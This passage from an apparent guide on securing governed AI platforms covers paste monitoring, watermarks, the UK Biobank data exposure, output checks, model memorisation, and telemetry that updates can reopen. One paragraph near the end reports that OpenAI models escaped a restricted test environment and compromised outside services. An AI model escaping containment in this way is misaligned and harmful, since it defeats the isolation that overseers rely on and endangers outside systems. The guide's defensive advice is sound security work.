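| As above | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Detection rises to 99% | 990 | 1,980 | 33% |
| False alarms fall to 0.2% | 900 | 198 | 82% |
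| Only 0.1% of pastes are sensitive | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 6% of pastes are sensitive | 5,400 | 1,880 | 74% |

Suppliers often advertise detection rates, but a buyer should ask about false alarms first and measure them on the organisation's own text. The buyer should also test detection on paraphrases, because a tool that detects 90% of copied documents could miss nearly all of a model's summaries.

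The 1% is an assumption, but it is not far from the published figures. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) found sensitive data in more than 6% of workplace AI conversations. Akamai puts the average conversation at about five prompts, so if only one prompt in each such conversation were sensitive, the rate per prompt would be about 1.2%. KQ2 cites a much higher figure from the monitoring company Cyberhaven, which classed roughly 11% of what employees paste into chatbots as sensitive. LayerX and Cyberhaven may well define "sensitive" differently.

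A governed AI platform can largely avoid this problem. Nearly everything on it is sensitive, so software gains little by judging the content of each paste. It can check the destination instead, allowing pastes between windows of the same project and blocking those to any outside program. Data loss prevention (DLP) software is more useful on the analyst's ordinary computer, where it offers a second chance to catch text she has retyped from the platform.

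### Watermarks identify a leak after the event

A visible watermark puts the user's name and the time across the screen in pale letters. It discourages photographs, and if one appears in a newspaper, the regulator can tell whose session it shows. The user may not have taken the photograph, since a colleague could have photographed an unattended screen. Cropping can remove the name, and the watermark makes the text beneath it harder to read for staff who use the screen all day.

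Hidden watermarks are small changes to the image, such as slight shifts in spacing or brightness, that software can later read. Some survive being photographed, though blur or heavy compression may destroy them. No image watermark survives retyping, because the person copies only the words.

A watermark in the wording of an output can survive copying by hand. If a 120-word summary has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, the platform can produce 2^10, or 1,024, versions and give each reader a different one. If someone retypes the whole summary exactly, the wording identifies that reader. If they retype a half that contains five of the ten places, up to 32 readers match. The method fails if they paraphrase the summary, and two readers who compare their copies will notice the differences.

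Watermarking a model's output by swapping synonyms can change its meaning. In reports on medicines, for example, "severe" describes how intense a reaction is, while "serious" describes its consequences. The regulator would do better to use visible watermarks, which leave the model's wording unchanged.

### What strict blocking does to staff

According to LayerX's October 2025 report, the average employee pastes 46 times a day across all office applications. At that rate, about 2,200 people make 100,000 pastes a day, and 1,980 false alarms would mean nearly one per person per day. If each alarm blocks the paste, employees will learn within a week that the alarms are usually wrong, and they will then dismiss the correct ones too.

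Monitoring has other drawbacks. Software that reads every paste also reads those in messages to a doctor, a union representative or a spouse. If it keeps the text of the pastes it flags, its log becomes another collection of secrets that needs the same protection as the originals and probably has different administrators. The operator can reduce both problems by recording only the time, the destination and the rule that applied, and by deciding in advance who may view the log and for what purpose, but investigators will then have less to work with.

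Blocking one way of copying text can make a leak worse and harder to detect, because people with a deadline tend to find another. An analyst who cannot paste a paragraph may photograph it, which moves the text from a monitored computer to a private phone that may back up its pictures to a cloud service. She may also email material home, if the platform lets her. Verizon gives convenience as the motive in 60% of breaches in which people misused their legitimate access, and a common example is emailing company data to a personal account to work from home.

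Staff also conceal their AI use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against their employer's policy, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The survey does not show that strict rules caused the concealment, since some people may have wanted credit for the work. Either way, an operator that sees few violations should not assume that few occur.

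Some products, such as LayerX's, can record a paste, warn the user, block it unless the user gives a reason, or block it outright. The regulator could block pastes from the platform to outside programs and only warn about doubtful text on ordinary computers. Asking for reasons also helps the operator find missing workflows, for example when forty people a week write "need the figures for the Tuesday meeting".

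Verizon's data contributors report that a small group of people usually accounts for many of the policy violations. Some of them may just do the most work with AI, so asking what they are trying to get done is a better first step than discipline. Asking takes little effort and may also uncover the rare person who is stealing.

### Removing the reason to copy

In the survey of 48,000 people, 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work. Of those users, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Lawrence argues in *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* that employees turn to unauthorised tools when the company's own fall short. He is a general manager at IBM, which sells AI to companies, but the US official, who had nothing to sell, had the same complaint about government systems and got more done with a paid subscription at home.

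Approved tools may draw people away from personal accounts, though the evidence is thin. In LayerX's earlier 2025 report, 71.6% of requests to AI tools came from personal accounts. In Akamai's 2026 report, 47% of conversations did. Companies may have bought more licences in between, but the reports count different things and may cover different customers. Even under company email addresses, 14.4% of conversations ran on personal subscriptions, outside the company's contract.

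An approved tool has to match the public one on the tasks for which people copy outputs by hand. The regulator could ask its analysts what they retyped last week and promise not to punish anyone for the answer. If most of it was fault counts for a weekly spreadsheet, a workflow could produce the table without patients' names and send it to the output check. The reviewer would have to answer the same afternoon, because analysts who had to wait two days would go back to copying into their notebooks.

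A better tool reduces the number of honest people who copy outputs by hand, which makes the remaining cases easier to notice. It does not stop deliberate theft, and it gives everyone more summaries worth stealing. For the regulator, visible watermarks, leaving names out by default and a remote desktop that blocks copying text out through the clipboard would add little daily inconvenience. Phone-free rooms and outright blocking on ordinary computers are better kept for projects where a single leaked paragraph would do lasting harm.

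## Reviewing files before they leave the platform

Someone can copy a paragraph by hand, but they have to export a file to take half a million records. The platform can hold that file for review before it leaves. UK Biobank had no such check in April 2026, when its participants' records appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site. Its research data platform wasn't built for AI, but it relied on registered users, approved projects, logs and a block on downloads, much as a governed AI platform does.

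### How the UK Biobank records got out

UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. From 2012, it let approved researchers download the data to their own computers, without names or other direct identifiers. In 2024, it moved nearly all of these researchers to a cloud platform and marked its files there as non-downloadable.

The download block applied only to files UK Biobank had supplied, according to the Oversight Committee report it published in June 2026 (UK Biobank, 2026). Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because journals require summary statistics and other results. The only safeguards against someone putting participants' records into a file and presenting it as results were a written rule and a training course.

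UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until output checks existed, but it left the health records already there without that protection. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential pointed out the same weakness in *Annex 4 UK Biobank*, which describes the platform as operating "seemingly without output checking".

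On April 14 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say its data were for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar databases, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these advertised coded health records for all 500,000 participants.

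UK Biobank's analysts could match the data in the listings to particular research projects. In one case, a postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had used a registered researcher's account. The platform introduced a second login step after alerts about suspicious activity, but it does little to prevent this if the account's owner is willing to help.

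Nobody has explained the remaining listing. Its screenshot showed participant numbers issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The lead researcher there contacted the seller and reviewed the dataset on offer, which had instead been issued to a project at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank still banned Chao-Yang and its partner hospital, though it may reconsider when the investigation ends.

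### What the investigators could not establish

UK Biobank already paid a company to watch the internet for its data, but neither the company nor UK Biobank's other controls found the listings. The committee's independent risk expert concluded that without the tip UK Biobank might never have known about them. The platform's supplier looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

The supplier has since handed over archived audit logs going back to mid-2024, which could help show whether other people exported records in the same way without advertising them. But UK Biobank warns that the logs may be incomplete, so finding no further suspicious exports would be only weak evidence that there were none.

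The hospitals reported the borrowed logins, and UK Biobank could not verify their reports independently. The Second Xiangya project had run for several years and held data downloaded under the old rules, so an old copy is another possible source. The committee accepts the hospital's account that the postgraduate exported the data from the platform, but cites no log entry confirming it.

The committee also believes that nobody bought the data, but admits it does not know who the sellers were, what they wanted or who stood to benefit. UK Biobank's contractor obtained participants' records connected with one listing, and the Chao-Yang researcher obtained a dataset from another seller. At least some sellers could therefore supply data, which makes the lack of a confirmed sale only slightly reassuring.

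An output check would not have prevented every exposure. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data* cites a Guardian report, published about a month before the listings, that approved researchers had repeatedly put participants' data online by accident. They had downloaded the data legitimately, then included parts of it when they published their analysis code. The committee gives no count of these cases. Under UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, software now searches the main code-sharing sites every day, and people confirm what it finds.

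Many old copies remain outside the platform. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before the change in 2024, and about 700 had not confirmed that they deleted their copies when their agreements ended. The committee writes that once an output check is in place "the occurrence of the Incident should no longer be possible". This can be true only of exports from the platform, and only if the check makes no mistakes.

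### Closure and a slow return

On April 23 UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, stopped analyses that were still running, and emailed 28,582 researchers. It expected to reopen in early May. The original plan was to strictly limit the size of exported files and review exports daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*.

The June report replaced this plan with a stricter one, under which the platform would stay closed until an output check existed, probably a manual one at first. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, then announced a different plan, a phased return from September in which researchers could analyse data but download nothing. Collins promised manual checks with "only limited capacity" later in the year and automated checks by early 2027. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*,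 the return also depended on assurance from outside experts and approval from the public bodies that supply health records. UK Biobank was also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources.

In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could log in. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that on October 22 Collins said an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its requirements. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on December 16 about the "staged reopening" and what they may take off the platform. Access therefore seems to be returning after more than seven months, but UK Biobank does not appear to have announced that downloads have resumed.

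The automated checks have also been delayed. In April, UK Biobank expected them around the end of 2026. The summary of the June report gives early 2027, but the timetable in its annex shows the decision software being ready between April and June 2027.

The closure interrupted researchers' analyses and threatened thesis deadlines, and UK Biobank extended every project by six months. By May 22, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

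### The Five Safes

Many secure research environments organise their controls under the Five Safes framework. The UK's Office for National Statistics first published it in 2003, with four parts. Each part concerns a different way research access can go wrong. UK Biobank lists how it met each part, and the listings show how well its arrangements worked.

| Part | What the operator has to judge | UK Biobank's arrangement | What happened |
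|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Whether the purpose is acceptable | Approval for health research in the public interest | The projects had approval, but selling data was no part of them |
| Safe people | Whether the users are trustworthy | Checks on every registered researcher | Two unregistered people used other people's accounts |
| Safe settings | Whether the environment prevents misuse | Contract terms, and later the cloud platform | Participants' records could leave in files presented as results |
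| Safe data | How much the data reveal about a person | No names, addresses or NHS numbers | The listed data contained no direct identifiers |
| Safe outputs | Whether the results reveal anyone | Review of researchers' publications | The files left without any review |

The last row shows how an operator can nominally satisfy the framework. UK Biobank counted its review of publications as its control on outputs, but a paper appears long after the underlying file has left the platform, and someone who sells data has no reason to write one. The framework sets no minimum standard for any of its parts. medConfidential complained that nobody independent had assessed whether UK Biobank met the framework.

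Removing identifiers limited the harm. UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant from its data without the participant's help, but it concedes that a determined person could do so by combining the data with other sources.

### The steps of an output check

Suppose the analyst at the medicines regulator wants to send the pump's manufacturer a spreadsheet of faults. A sound output check has five steps:

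1. She submits the file. The system locks it and computes its hash, so that nobody can change it during the review.
2. She states who will receive the file and why, what each column means, and how many patients are behind each figure.
3. Software scans the file for patient numbers, rows that describe one person, very small counts and hidden content.
4. A reviewer from outside her project reads the file and approves it, refuses it, or asks for changes.
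5. The system releases the exact file whose hash the reviewer approved. It keeps a copy with the request and the decision.

The stated purpose helps the reviewer notice data the recipient does not need. The manufacturer needs the serial numbers of the faulty pumps, but probably not the patients' ages. Without a stated purpose, the reviewer can judge only whether the file looks dangerous, and will tend to approve unnecessary columns that look harmless.

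Hidden content often causes honest mistakes. A chart pasted into a report may include the full table behind it, and a document may still contain deleted paragraphs. Accepting only plain text, simple tables and flat images removes much of this risk, though some people will have to rebuild their formatting afterwards.

If information leaks, an investigator can compare the leaked text with the retained copy of what left the platform. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from the UK Biobank case that oversight should continue after an organisation has granted access, and a record of released files supports that oversight. The copies are themselves sensitive, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

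### How two harmless totals reveal one patient

The regulator refuses to release any figure based on fewer than ten patients. In March the analyst asks to release a table about one hospital, and the reviewer approves it:

- The 12 patients treated with the pump spent 96 nights in hospital in total.

In April a colleague asks to release a table about adults only. Eleven of the same 12 patients were adults:

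- The 11 adult patients spent 61 nights in hospital in total.

Both figures pass the rule, but subtracting one from the other (96 − 61 = 35) shows that the one child spent 35 nights in hospital. Anyone who knows which child was treated there, such as a neighbour or a teacher, can now work out how long that child stayed. If the tables had given the cost of treatment or the number of psychiatric appointments, subtraction would have revealed those too.

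Publishing averages instead of totals hardly helps. The averages, rounded to one decimal place, are 8.0 nights for all patients and 5.5 for the adults. Multiplying each by its number of patients gives 96 and 60.5. The adults' total must be a whole number, so it was 60 or 61, and the child must have stayed 36 or 35 nights.

Rounding the totals to the nearest 10 gives 100 and 60. The child's stay could then be anything from 31 to 49 nights, which still shows that it was long. Rounding to the nearest 50 gives 100 and 50, so the stay could be anything from 1 to 99 nights. This protects the child but makes the figures nearly useless for comparing hospitals.

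UK Biobank tells researchers who publish results to round counts to a base of at least five, suppress very small numbers, and calculate totals from the rounded or remaining figures. Under the rounding rule, 12 and 11 patients both become 10, which hides the one-person difference between the groups. The numbers of nights need separate protection. The simplest remedy here is to refuse the April table or combine the hospital with others until there are at least ten children.

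The April reviewer can take either step only if someone remembers the March table, which a different reviewer may have approved for a different project. If the regulator has already released 200 tables about the hospital, the reviewer has to compare the new one with all of them, and dangerous combinations can involve three or more tables. Software is much better than a person at this search if the platform has kept the old tables in a format the software can read. A person still has to decide whether the difference reveals anything that matters.

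The rule of ten also doesn't account for tables published elsewhere. If the hospital publishes its own figure for adults in its annual report, combining that figure with the regulator's March table is enough to expose the child.

### When the output is text written by a model

The same fact can leave the platform in a sentence. A model's summary might read, "Most patients went home within a week, but one child stayed for five weeks." A scan for small counts would miss this because it looks for numbers in table cells. The sentence also contains no name or patient number for a scan to find.

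Text also mixes general findings with details about individuals, and the model selects which details to include. Two summaries of the same sixty reports can therefore carry different risks, so approval of the first is little evidence that the second is safe to release. A reviewer has to read each summary and judge whether each sentence describes a group or a person, and whether someone could identify that person.

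Checking a summary against its sources takes far longer than reading the summary. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read the analyst's paragraph in half a minute but needs three hours and 20 minutes for the sixty reports. No reviewer will read that much for every request. The platform can reduce the reading by showing, beside each sentence, the passages that the model apparently drew on. The reviewer then has perhaps a dozen passages to read, though the model or the search software may have picked the wrong ones.

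For routine work, the operator can have the model fill in a table instead of writing a free summary. The table has fixed columns, such as fault type, pump version and month, and the model may enter only values from a list. Ordinary software can check such a table for small groups. This would suit the weekly fault counts that analysts retype into spreadsheets, but it cannot replace an explanation of why the pumps failed.

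Invented details also complicate the review. If the model's summary says that a patient had diabetes and no report mentions it, that sentence reveals no real information, but it may still harm someone whom readers think they recognise. The reviewer should return the summary as inaccurate, even though the official purpose of the check is to protect secrets.

### When the output is a trained model

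A reviewer can read a summary, but a trained model is a file of numbers, from which the reviewer can learn almost nothing about what the model has retained from its training data. UK Biobank sees "a reasonable prospect" that users could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce some of them. In June its committee asked for a faster review of this risk. The PHG Foundation wants the UK's planned national health data service to explain how it will deal with models that memorise data.

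The risk that a released model will expose patient data depends heavily on the kind of model. A formula with 20 coefficients, fitted to 500,000 people, can hold very little information about any one of them. Some methods keep part of the training data by design. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by comparing a new patient with stored ones, so releasing it means releasing those patients' records. A decision tree sorts people into smaller and smaller groups, and if one branch ends with a single patient, the tree reveals that patient's result, just as a table with a count of one would.

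Large neural networks have ample room to memorise data. A database with 50 two-byte coded entries for each of 500,000 people occupies 50 megabytes. A network with a billion two-byte weights occupies two gigabytes, 40 times as much. This does not mean that training copies the table into the weights, but the model's size does not rule it out.

A model can also leak patient information without reproducing a record. Models are often more confident about the examples they were trained on than about new ones. For example, a model might give the right diagnosis with 99% confidence for patients in its training data and 70% confidence for similar patients outside it. Someone who already has a patient's details can enter them and guess from the model's confidence whether that patient was in the data. If the researchers trained the model only on patients at an HIV clinic, a correct guess reveals the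 patient's diagnosis.

An operator can test for both problems before release. The team adds a few invented records to the training data and later tries to make the model repeat them. It also compares the model's confidence on training records with its confidence on records it has never seen. Failing either test is a good reason to refuse release, but passing is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these attempts did not work. Somebody outside may try better ones for years.

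Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on guessing the attack. It adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result very much. In its basic form, the condition is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one person's record, M is the training procedure, and S is any set of models that could result. ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any outcome. If ε is 0.1, including the record makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 8, the limit is a factor of almost 3,000, which guarantees very little. An operator who hears that a model is "differentially private" should therefore ask for the value of ε. More noise makes the model less accurate, often most for rare diseases, because it learns about them from few patients.

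Keeping the model on the platform is often the safest choice. Researchers can take out its accuracy figures and a description of how they built it, which may be all a journal requires. If outsiders need its predictions, they can send requests through the gateway, where the operator can limit and log them. Answers to many requests can still reveal something about the training data, but the operator can switch off the service, unlike a released file, which nobody can recall.

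An agency that trains a language model on secret reports, as Palantir's offline product allows, should classify the resulting weights at the same level as the reports. The output check should treat any request to export the weights as exceptional.

### When requests outnumber reviewers

Careful review takes time, and a service with many users can run out of it. Suppose researchers submit 120 requests a day and the reviewers can clear 80. The backlog grows by 40 requests a day:

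backlog after t days = (120 − 80) × t

After 20 working days, the queue holds 800 requests. Reviewers need ten working days to clear that many, so a file submitted that afternoon waits two weeks. After 40 working days, the wait is four weeks. Researchers will start submitting files early in case they need them, which lengthens the queue, and some will go back to copying results from the screen.

If each request takes half an hour, five reviewers working eight hours a day can clear 80 requests. Eight reviewers could clear 128, enough to keep up with 120 new requests a day, but with room for only eight more, they would need 100 working days to clear a backlog of 800. It is much easier to start with enough reviewers than to catch up later.

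UK Biobank faced this problem on a larger scale. It estimated that checking outputs by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, which would cost £4 million a year at an assumed £50,000 each. UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), a tender notice from February, offers about £2 million for software that would make most of the decisions, under a contract of three years or more. The notice calls a manual process "neither desirable nor feasible" and says that manual systems "do not provide a failsafe".

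The planned software would rate each file green for pass, amber for unclear or red for fail, and people would review the amber ones. The ratings would combine a score for how much the file reveals with a score for the researcher's credibility. The credibility score is a doubtful guide to intent because it is tied to an account. In two of the three listings, an unregistered person had used a registered colleague's account. That person's files would be rated using the colleague's good score.

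UK Biobank is right that people make mistakes and that 80 reviewers would not all apply the same standard. Software applies its rules consistently and can compare a new table with thousands of old ones. But consistency does not help if the rules miss an identifying detail, and somebody who knows the data may see at once that "one patient at the island clinic" identifies a person. UK Biobank describes its system as the first of its kind and has not finished it, so no performance record exists to show whether it reviews files better than people do. The notice does not mention trained models.

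The weaker part of UK Biobank's position was having no check while it prepared the automated one. It finished restricting downloads in August 2024, opened the tender in February 2026 and expects the complete system in 2027. A small manual service, with a limited number of exports per project, would have delayed many papers, but it would probably have disrupted research less than the closure did. UK Biobank now plans to start with such a service.

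An operator with too few reviewers has four main ways to reduce their work:

| Response | Effect on 120 requests a day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Stops bulk exports with almost no staff time | Small sensitive files, and large exports split into small ones |
| Sampling | Reviewers read 80, and 40 leave unread | One bad file in three |
| Risk tiers | All 120 get a review, but of different length | Files that users or software put in the wrong tier |
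| Automation | Software decides on most, and people read the rest | Whatever its rules do not cover |

A size limit is the quickest control to introduce. The operator should apply it to each project's weekly total as well as to single files. But one megabyte can hold 50,000 rows of 20 characters, and a summary that names a patient takes up less than a kilobyte. The limit also blocks legitimate large files such as medical images. A limit would have made taking records on 500,000 people harder, so it was a reasonable emergency measure for UK Biobank but a poor substitute for reading the files.

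Sampling is more likely to catch someone who repeatedly sends bad files than someone who sends only one. If reviewers choose 80 of the 120 files at random, someone who sends three bad files has less than a 4% chance of getting all of them through unread. But the first may leave the platform before a reviewer catches the second. That risk may be acceptable for material that is merely confidential, where the aim is to find careless users and retrain them, but not where one file could do lasting harm.

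Risk tiers let reviewers spend their time where it is most useful. Suppose 70 of the daily requests are tables in an approved format that take five minutes each, 42 are ordinary files that take half an hour, and eight are models or long texts that take an hour and a half. That adds up to just under 39 hours of work, and the five reviewers have 40 hours a day between them, so they can keep up without new hires, although the first busy week before a conference will create a queue. The platform should assign the tier from the file's contents, because users in a hurry tend to describe their files as simple.

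Suppose software passes 90 of the 120 daily files and leaves 30 for people, reducing their review time to 15 hours a day. If it is wrong about one passed file in 200, about 112 bad files leave the platform in a year of 250 working days. The operator can estimate this error rate by having reviewers use some of the time saved to read a random selection of passed files every week, without telling them what the software decided.

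The medicines regulator probably receives a few dozen requests a day and can have a person read every file, while software does the first scan and compares the file with earlier releases. It should publish its usual waiting time and add a reviewer when the wait passes one working day. If it cannot add one, it should limit how many files each project may submit and let urgent safety warnings go to the front of the queue.

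## Installing updates without restoring internet access

The output reviewer sees only submitted files, so the reviewer never sees the traffic when a program contacts its maker's servers on its own. Staff usually find these connections and switch them off when they first install a platform. The next update can switch them on again, and the analysts at the medicines regulator would probably not notice, because the software would work as before.

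### How Anytype's updates reconnected its users

The clearest published account of this comes from the makers of Anytype, a notes application. Anytype is not an AI platform, and it encrypts users' notes so that the company cannot read them, so the case is useful mainly for its mechanism. Users can choose a local-only mode, in which notes stay on their own devices. According to Anytype's *Port-mortem* (2026), published on February 18, some updates moved a small number of these users out of that mode. It happened in four steps:

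1. An automatic update shut the app down while the app was saving its settings.
2. In rare cases this left the settings file empty or incomplete, and there was no backup copy.
3. When the app started again, it could not read the file and used its built-in defaults.
4. The default network mode was the company's own network, so the app began to synchronise the notes there.

The same file held the colour theme, keyboard shortcuts and open tabs, so the affected users lost those too and could see that something was wrong. A model server has no colour theme, so its administrator might get no such warning.

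Anytype first wrote that deleting the content would fully remove users' worries. When a user replied that files in its cloud storage apparently could not be deleted, the company agreed that "fully" was too strong. The same fault would be much more serious on a governed AI platform, where documents may not be encrypted in a way that prevents the supplier from reading them.

The repaired app writes the whole settings file to disk before replacing the old one, keeps a backup, and restores it if the new file is damaged. The published list of changes does not include a new default. Operators of restricted platforms should prefer software that makes no outside connection when its settings file is missing.

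### Other ways an update can open a connection

Suppliers also change defaults on purpose. GitLab (2025) announced that version 18.0 would begin to collect records of individual actions from customers who run GitLab on their own machines. Previously, it had collected only totals from them. The records use pseudonymous user IDs and contain none of the customer's code, and GitLab's *FAQ* lists some installations as exempt by default. Other customers had to opt out to prevent collection. GitLab's *Event data* describes an installation setting that refuses collection, but it works only if set during the first installation. Version 18.9 added a setting that persists across upgrades.

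Administrators at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, saw the notice while upgrading and switched the collection off by hand on each of their GitLab installations. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Disable GitLab 18.0 data collection* (2025) records that one of them then noticed that Service Ping, an older usage report, was still on, and they disabled that too. Attentive administrators needed a second look to find both, even though the supplier had announced the change.

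A new component can add its own telemetry. GitHub (2026) began collecting usage data by default in version 2.91.0 of its command-line tool, and the opt-out does not cover extensions, which may collect their own data. Arize's *Phoenix Telemetry Update* announced the same kind of change for Phoenix, a tool for monitoring AI applications, and promised that customers' data would stay on their own machines.

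Even software that an operator buys to prevent leaks may send data to its maker. According to Forcepoint's *Telemetry settings*, the company's data loss prevention (DLP) product shows a notice during installations and upgrades, and telemetry is on by default once the administrator acknowledges the notice. The product sends version numbers, the customer's account name and various counts, but none of the content it inspects. Version 10.3.3 has this feature, version 10.4 lacks it, and the maintenance releases of 10.4 have it again. An operator who tested 10.4 and found no telemetry would therefore have to test again after a seemingly minor update.

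Programs also contact outside servers to look things up. Delinea's *Secret Server Telemetry* gives three reasons for the company's products to contact it: checking for updates, activating licences and reporting usage. The update check runs once a day and sends the installation's IP address. If the operator has configured a proxy (a machine that passes on web requests), one of NVIDIA's model servers tests its connection to five NVIDIA and Hugging Face addresses at start-up, even when nobody has requested a download. The operator can turn this test off by supplying an empty list of addresses.

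Sometimes staff open the connection themselves, as when an installer fails close to a deadline and an engineer lets the machine through the firewall for an hour. F5's *The little mistake that causes a breach* describes a start-up whose firewall list ended with a rule allowing all traffic. That rule overrode the hundreds of blocking rules before it, so for months the company in effect had no firewall. Nobody remembered adding the rule, and the author guesses that somebody had wanted to diagnose a fault. This is one anecdote from an ordinary company, but the reason such rules survive is general. People complain within minutes when a firewall blocks something they need, but they have no reason to complain when it allows too much, because everything still works.

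The list of permitted addresses can also be too broad from the start. *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations*, from the data-platform company Cloudera, lists 16 different entries for customers to permit so that its model catalogue works. One is an address where NVIDIA collects telemetry, and another is "*.cloudfront.net", where the asterisk stands for any name. CloudFront is Amazon's content delivery network, which distributes files for many unrelated organisations, so this entry permits traffic to all of them. The GitHub entry names a single Cloudera project, but a firewall that does not decrypt web traffic can normally read only the site's name, so it would have to permit all of GitHub or none of it.

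An installation that can reach these addresses has no air gap in the ordinary sense. Cloudera's heading seems to mean a network that reaches the internet only through a proxy. An operator who needs a real air gap can keep internal copies instead, but someone has to keep them up to date. In DataRobot's *NVIDIA NIM air-gap deployment guide*, staff copy the software into an internal registry and the model weights into internal storage, so the platform needs no outside address for either.

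### What AI components send unless told not to

GitLab's offline instructions use vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* describes anonymous reports that the program sends by default. A sample report contains a random identifier, the cloud provider, the type and number of processors, the amount of memory, the model's architecture and the version of vLLM, but no prompts. Operators can turn the reports off by creating a file with a particular name or by setting either of two environment variables, which are named values a program reads when it starts.

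GitLab's command for starting vLLM uses none of the three. This is harmless on a network with no route to the internet, since the reports cannot leave. But GitLab offers the same instructions for networks with "limited connectivity or restrictive firewall policies", where a report might get through. An update can also delete the opt-out file. Many operators run vLLM in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, and an update replaces the whole container, including any file created inside it.

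A hospital may not care whether strangers learn how many graphics processors it owns, but a defence ministry might. The greater concern for both is that a firewall that lets a usage report out may also let out other traffic to the same address.

The documentation of h2oGPT, an open-source program for chatting with models, defines three levels of offline operation:

- Level 0, the default, downloads fonts and other material from outside.
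- Level 1 keeps the server offline but still loads fonts from Google, because they look better.
- Level 2 replaces Google's fonts with local ones and is the level for air-gapped use.

Even at level 2, the web interface may request one small script from a content delivery network, and h2oGPT recommends blocking that request with a firewall. A web page's fonts and scripts load in the user's browser, so these requests come from the analyst's workstation, and an operator who monitored only the server would not see them.

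h2oGPT also records which buttons people click unless the operator switches this off. For one document database it uses, the documented opt-out may not stop all telemetry, and the remedy is to edit the database's program code. The h2oGPT installer for Linux makes this edit automatically, but anyone who later updates the database on its own would presumably overwrite it.

Hugging Face runs the most widely used site for downloading open models, and many other AI programs include its software. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* describes an offline setting that stops all calls to that site. Without this setting, the software checks the site for a newer version even when the machine already has the latest file. If the site doesn't respond within ten seconds, the software uses the local copy, so the only symptom on an isolated network is a delay, as with GitLab's customer portal.

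The offline setting turns on only if its value is "1", "on", "yes" or "true", in upper or lower case. Any other value leaves it off without an error, so an administrator who types "enabled" leaves the platform online. The setting also covers only Hugging Face's site, so telemetry from another company's component needs a separate opt-out. vLLM, Hugging Face, GitHub's tool and some of NVIDIA's software support a shared opt-out variable, DO_NOT_TRACK, which is worth setting everywhere, but other products use different names for theirs.

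Products from the same supplier can also differ in the telemetry they send. NVIDIA's *Telemetry* for NeMo Guardrails, a library that filters prompts and answers, describes reports sent at start-up and every ten minutes afterwards. These reports include which safety filters are active, but not prompts, answers or model names. NVIDIA's *Telemetry* for TensorRT-LLM, a program for running models, lists 234 settings that the program can report in one mode and 260 in another, all of them numbers or choices from fixed lists. A third NVIDIA product, a model service, has telemetry switched off by default. Operators therefore have to check each component, and check it again when its version changes.

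### Why the block belongs outside the updated machine

An update can undo all these opt-outs, because they are settings of the software it replaces. A firewall on the same machine is not much safer, because an installer usually runs with full administrative rights and can change the firewall's rules too. The dependable block is a separate device between the platform and outside networks that refuses every connection not on a short list. A different person should administer this device, so that the engineer who installs the update cannot also change what it allows.

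Opt-outs are still worth setting because they reduce the number of refused connections that staff have to look through and provide a second barrier if someone makes a mistake on the firewall. In NeMo Guardrails, however, an opt-out set after the program has started does not stop reports already under way, so the operator has to restart the program.

The firewall should log the connections it refuses. If it refuses a connection to an unfamiliar address the morning after an update, the operator can see from the log that the new version behaves differently, and no data has left the platform. Staff can identify a logged address in minutes if suppliers publish the addresses their software uses, as Anthropic does for its desktop app. The firewall should also send back an immediate refusal, because many programs keep waiting for a reply if it silently discards the request. Users then see a slow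 platform, and an engineer who has to fix the slowness may be tempted to open the connection.

The platform should also block lookups of internet addresses by having its name server resolve only the names of internal machines. A program looks up a site's IP address before connecting to it by name, and if the internal name server forwards that lookup outside the platform, some information has left before any connection is made.

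Isolation may also have to contain the AI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a restricted test environment and compromised outside services. Experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) then called for fuller isolation of such environments, including true air gaps.

If a connection does open, somebody has to be able to close it quickly. *Secure connectivity for operational technology*, guidance on industrial control systems from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in several other countries, includes an isolation plan among its principles. For a governed AI platform, the plan could be one page stating who may disconnect the platform at any hour, which cable to unplug or rule to change, and which work will stop.

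### The update procedure

If the regulator wants to install a new version of its gateway, taking the following steps in order catches most problems before the new version handles real documents.

1. **Obtain and verify the package outside.** A machine with internet access downloads the package and checks the supplier's digital signature, which shows who issued it. Two common copying tools drop the signatures of container packages, as GitLab warns, so this check has to come before the transfer. Staff record the package's hash for later comparison. They also confirm which versions belong together, since the newest helper package in GitLab's registry is often ahead of the one that a given version of GitLab requests.
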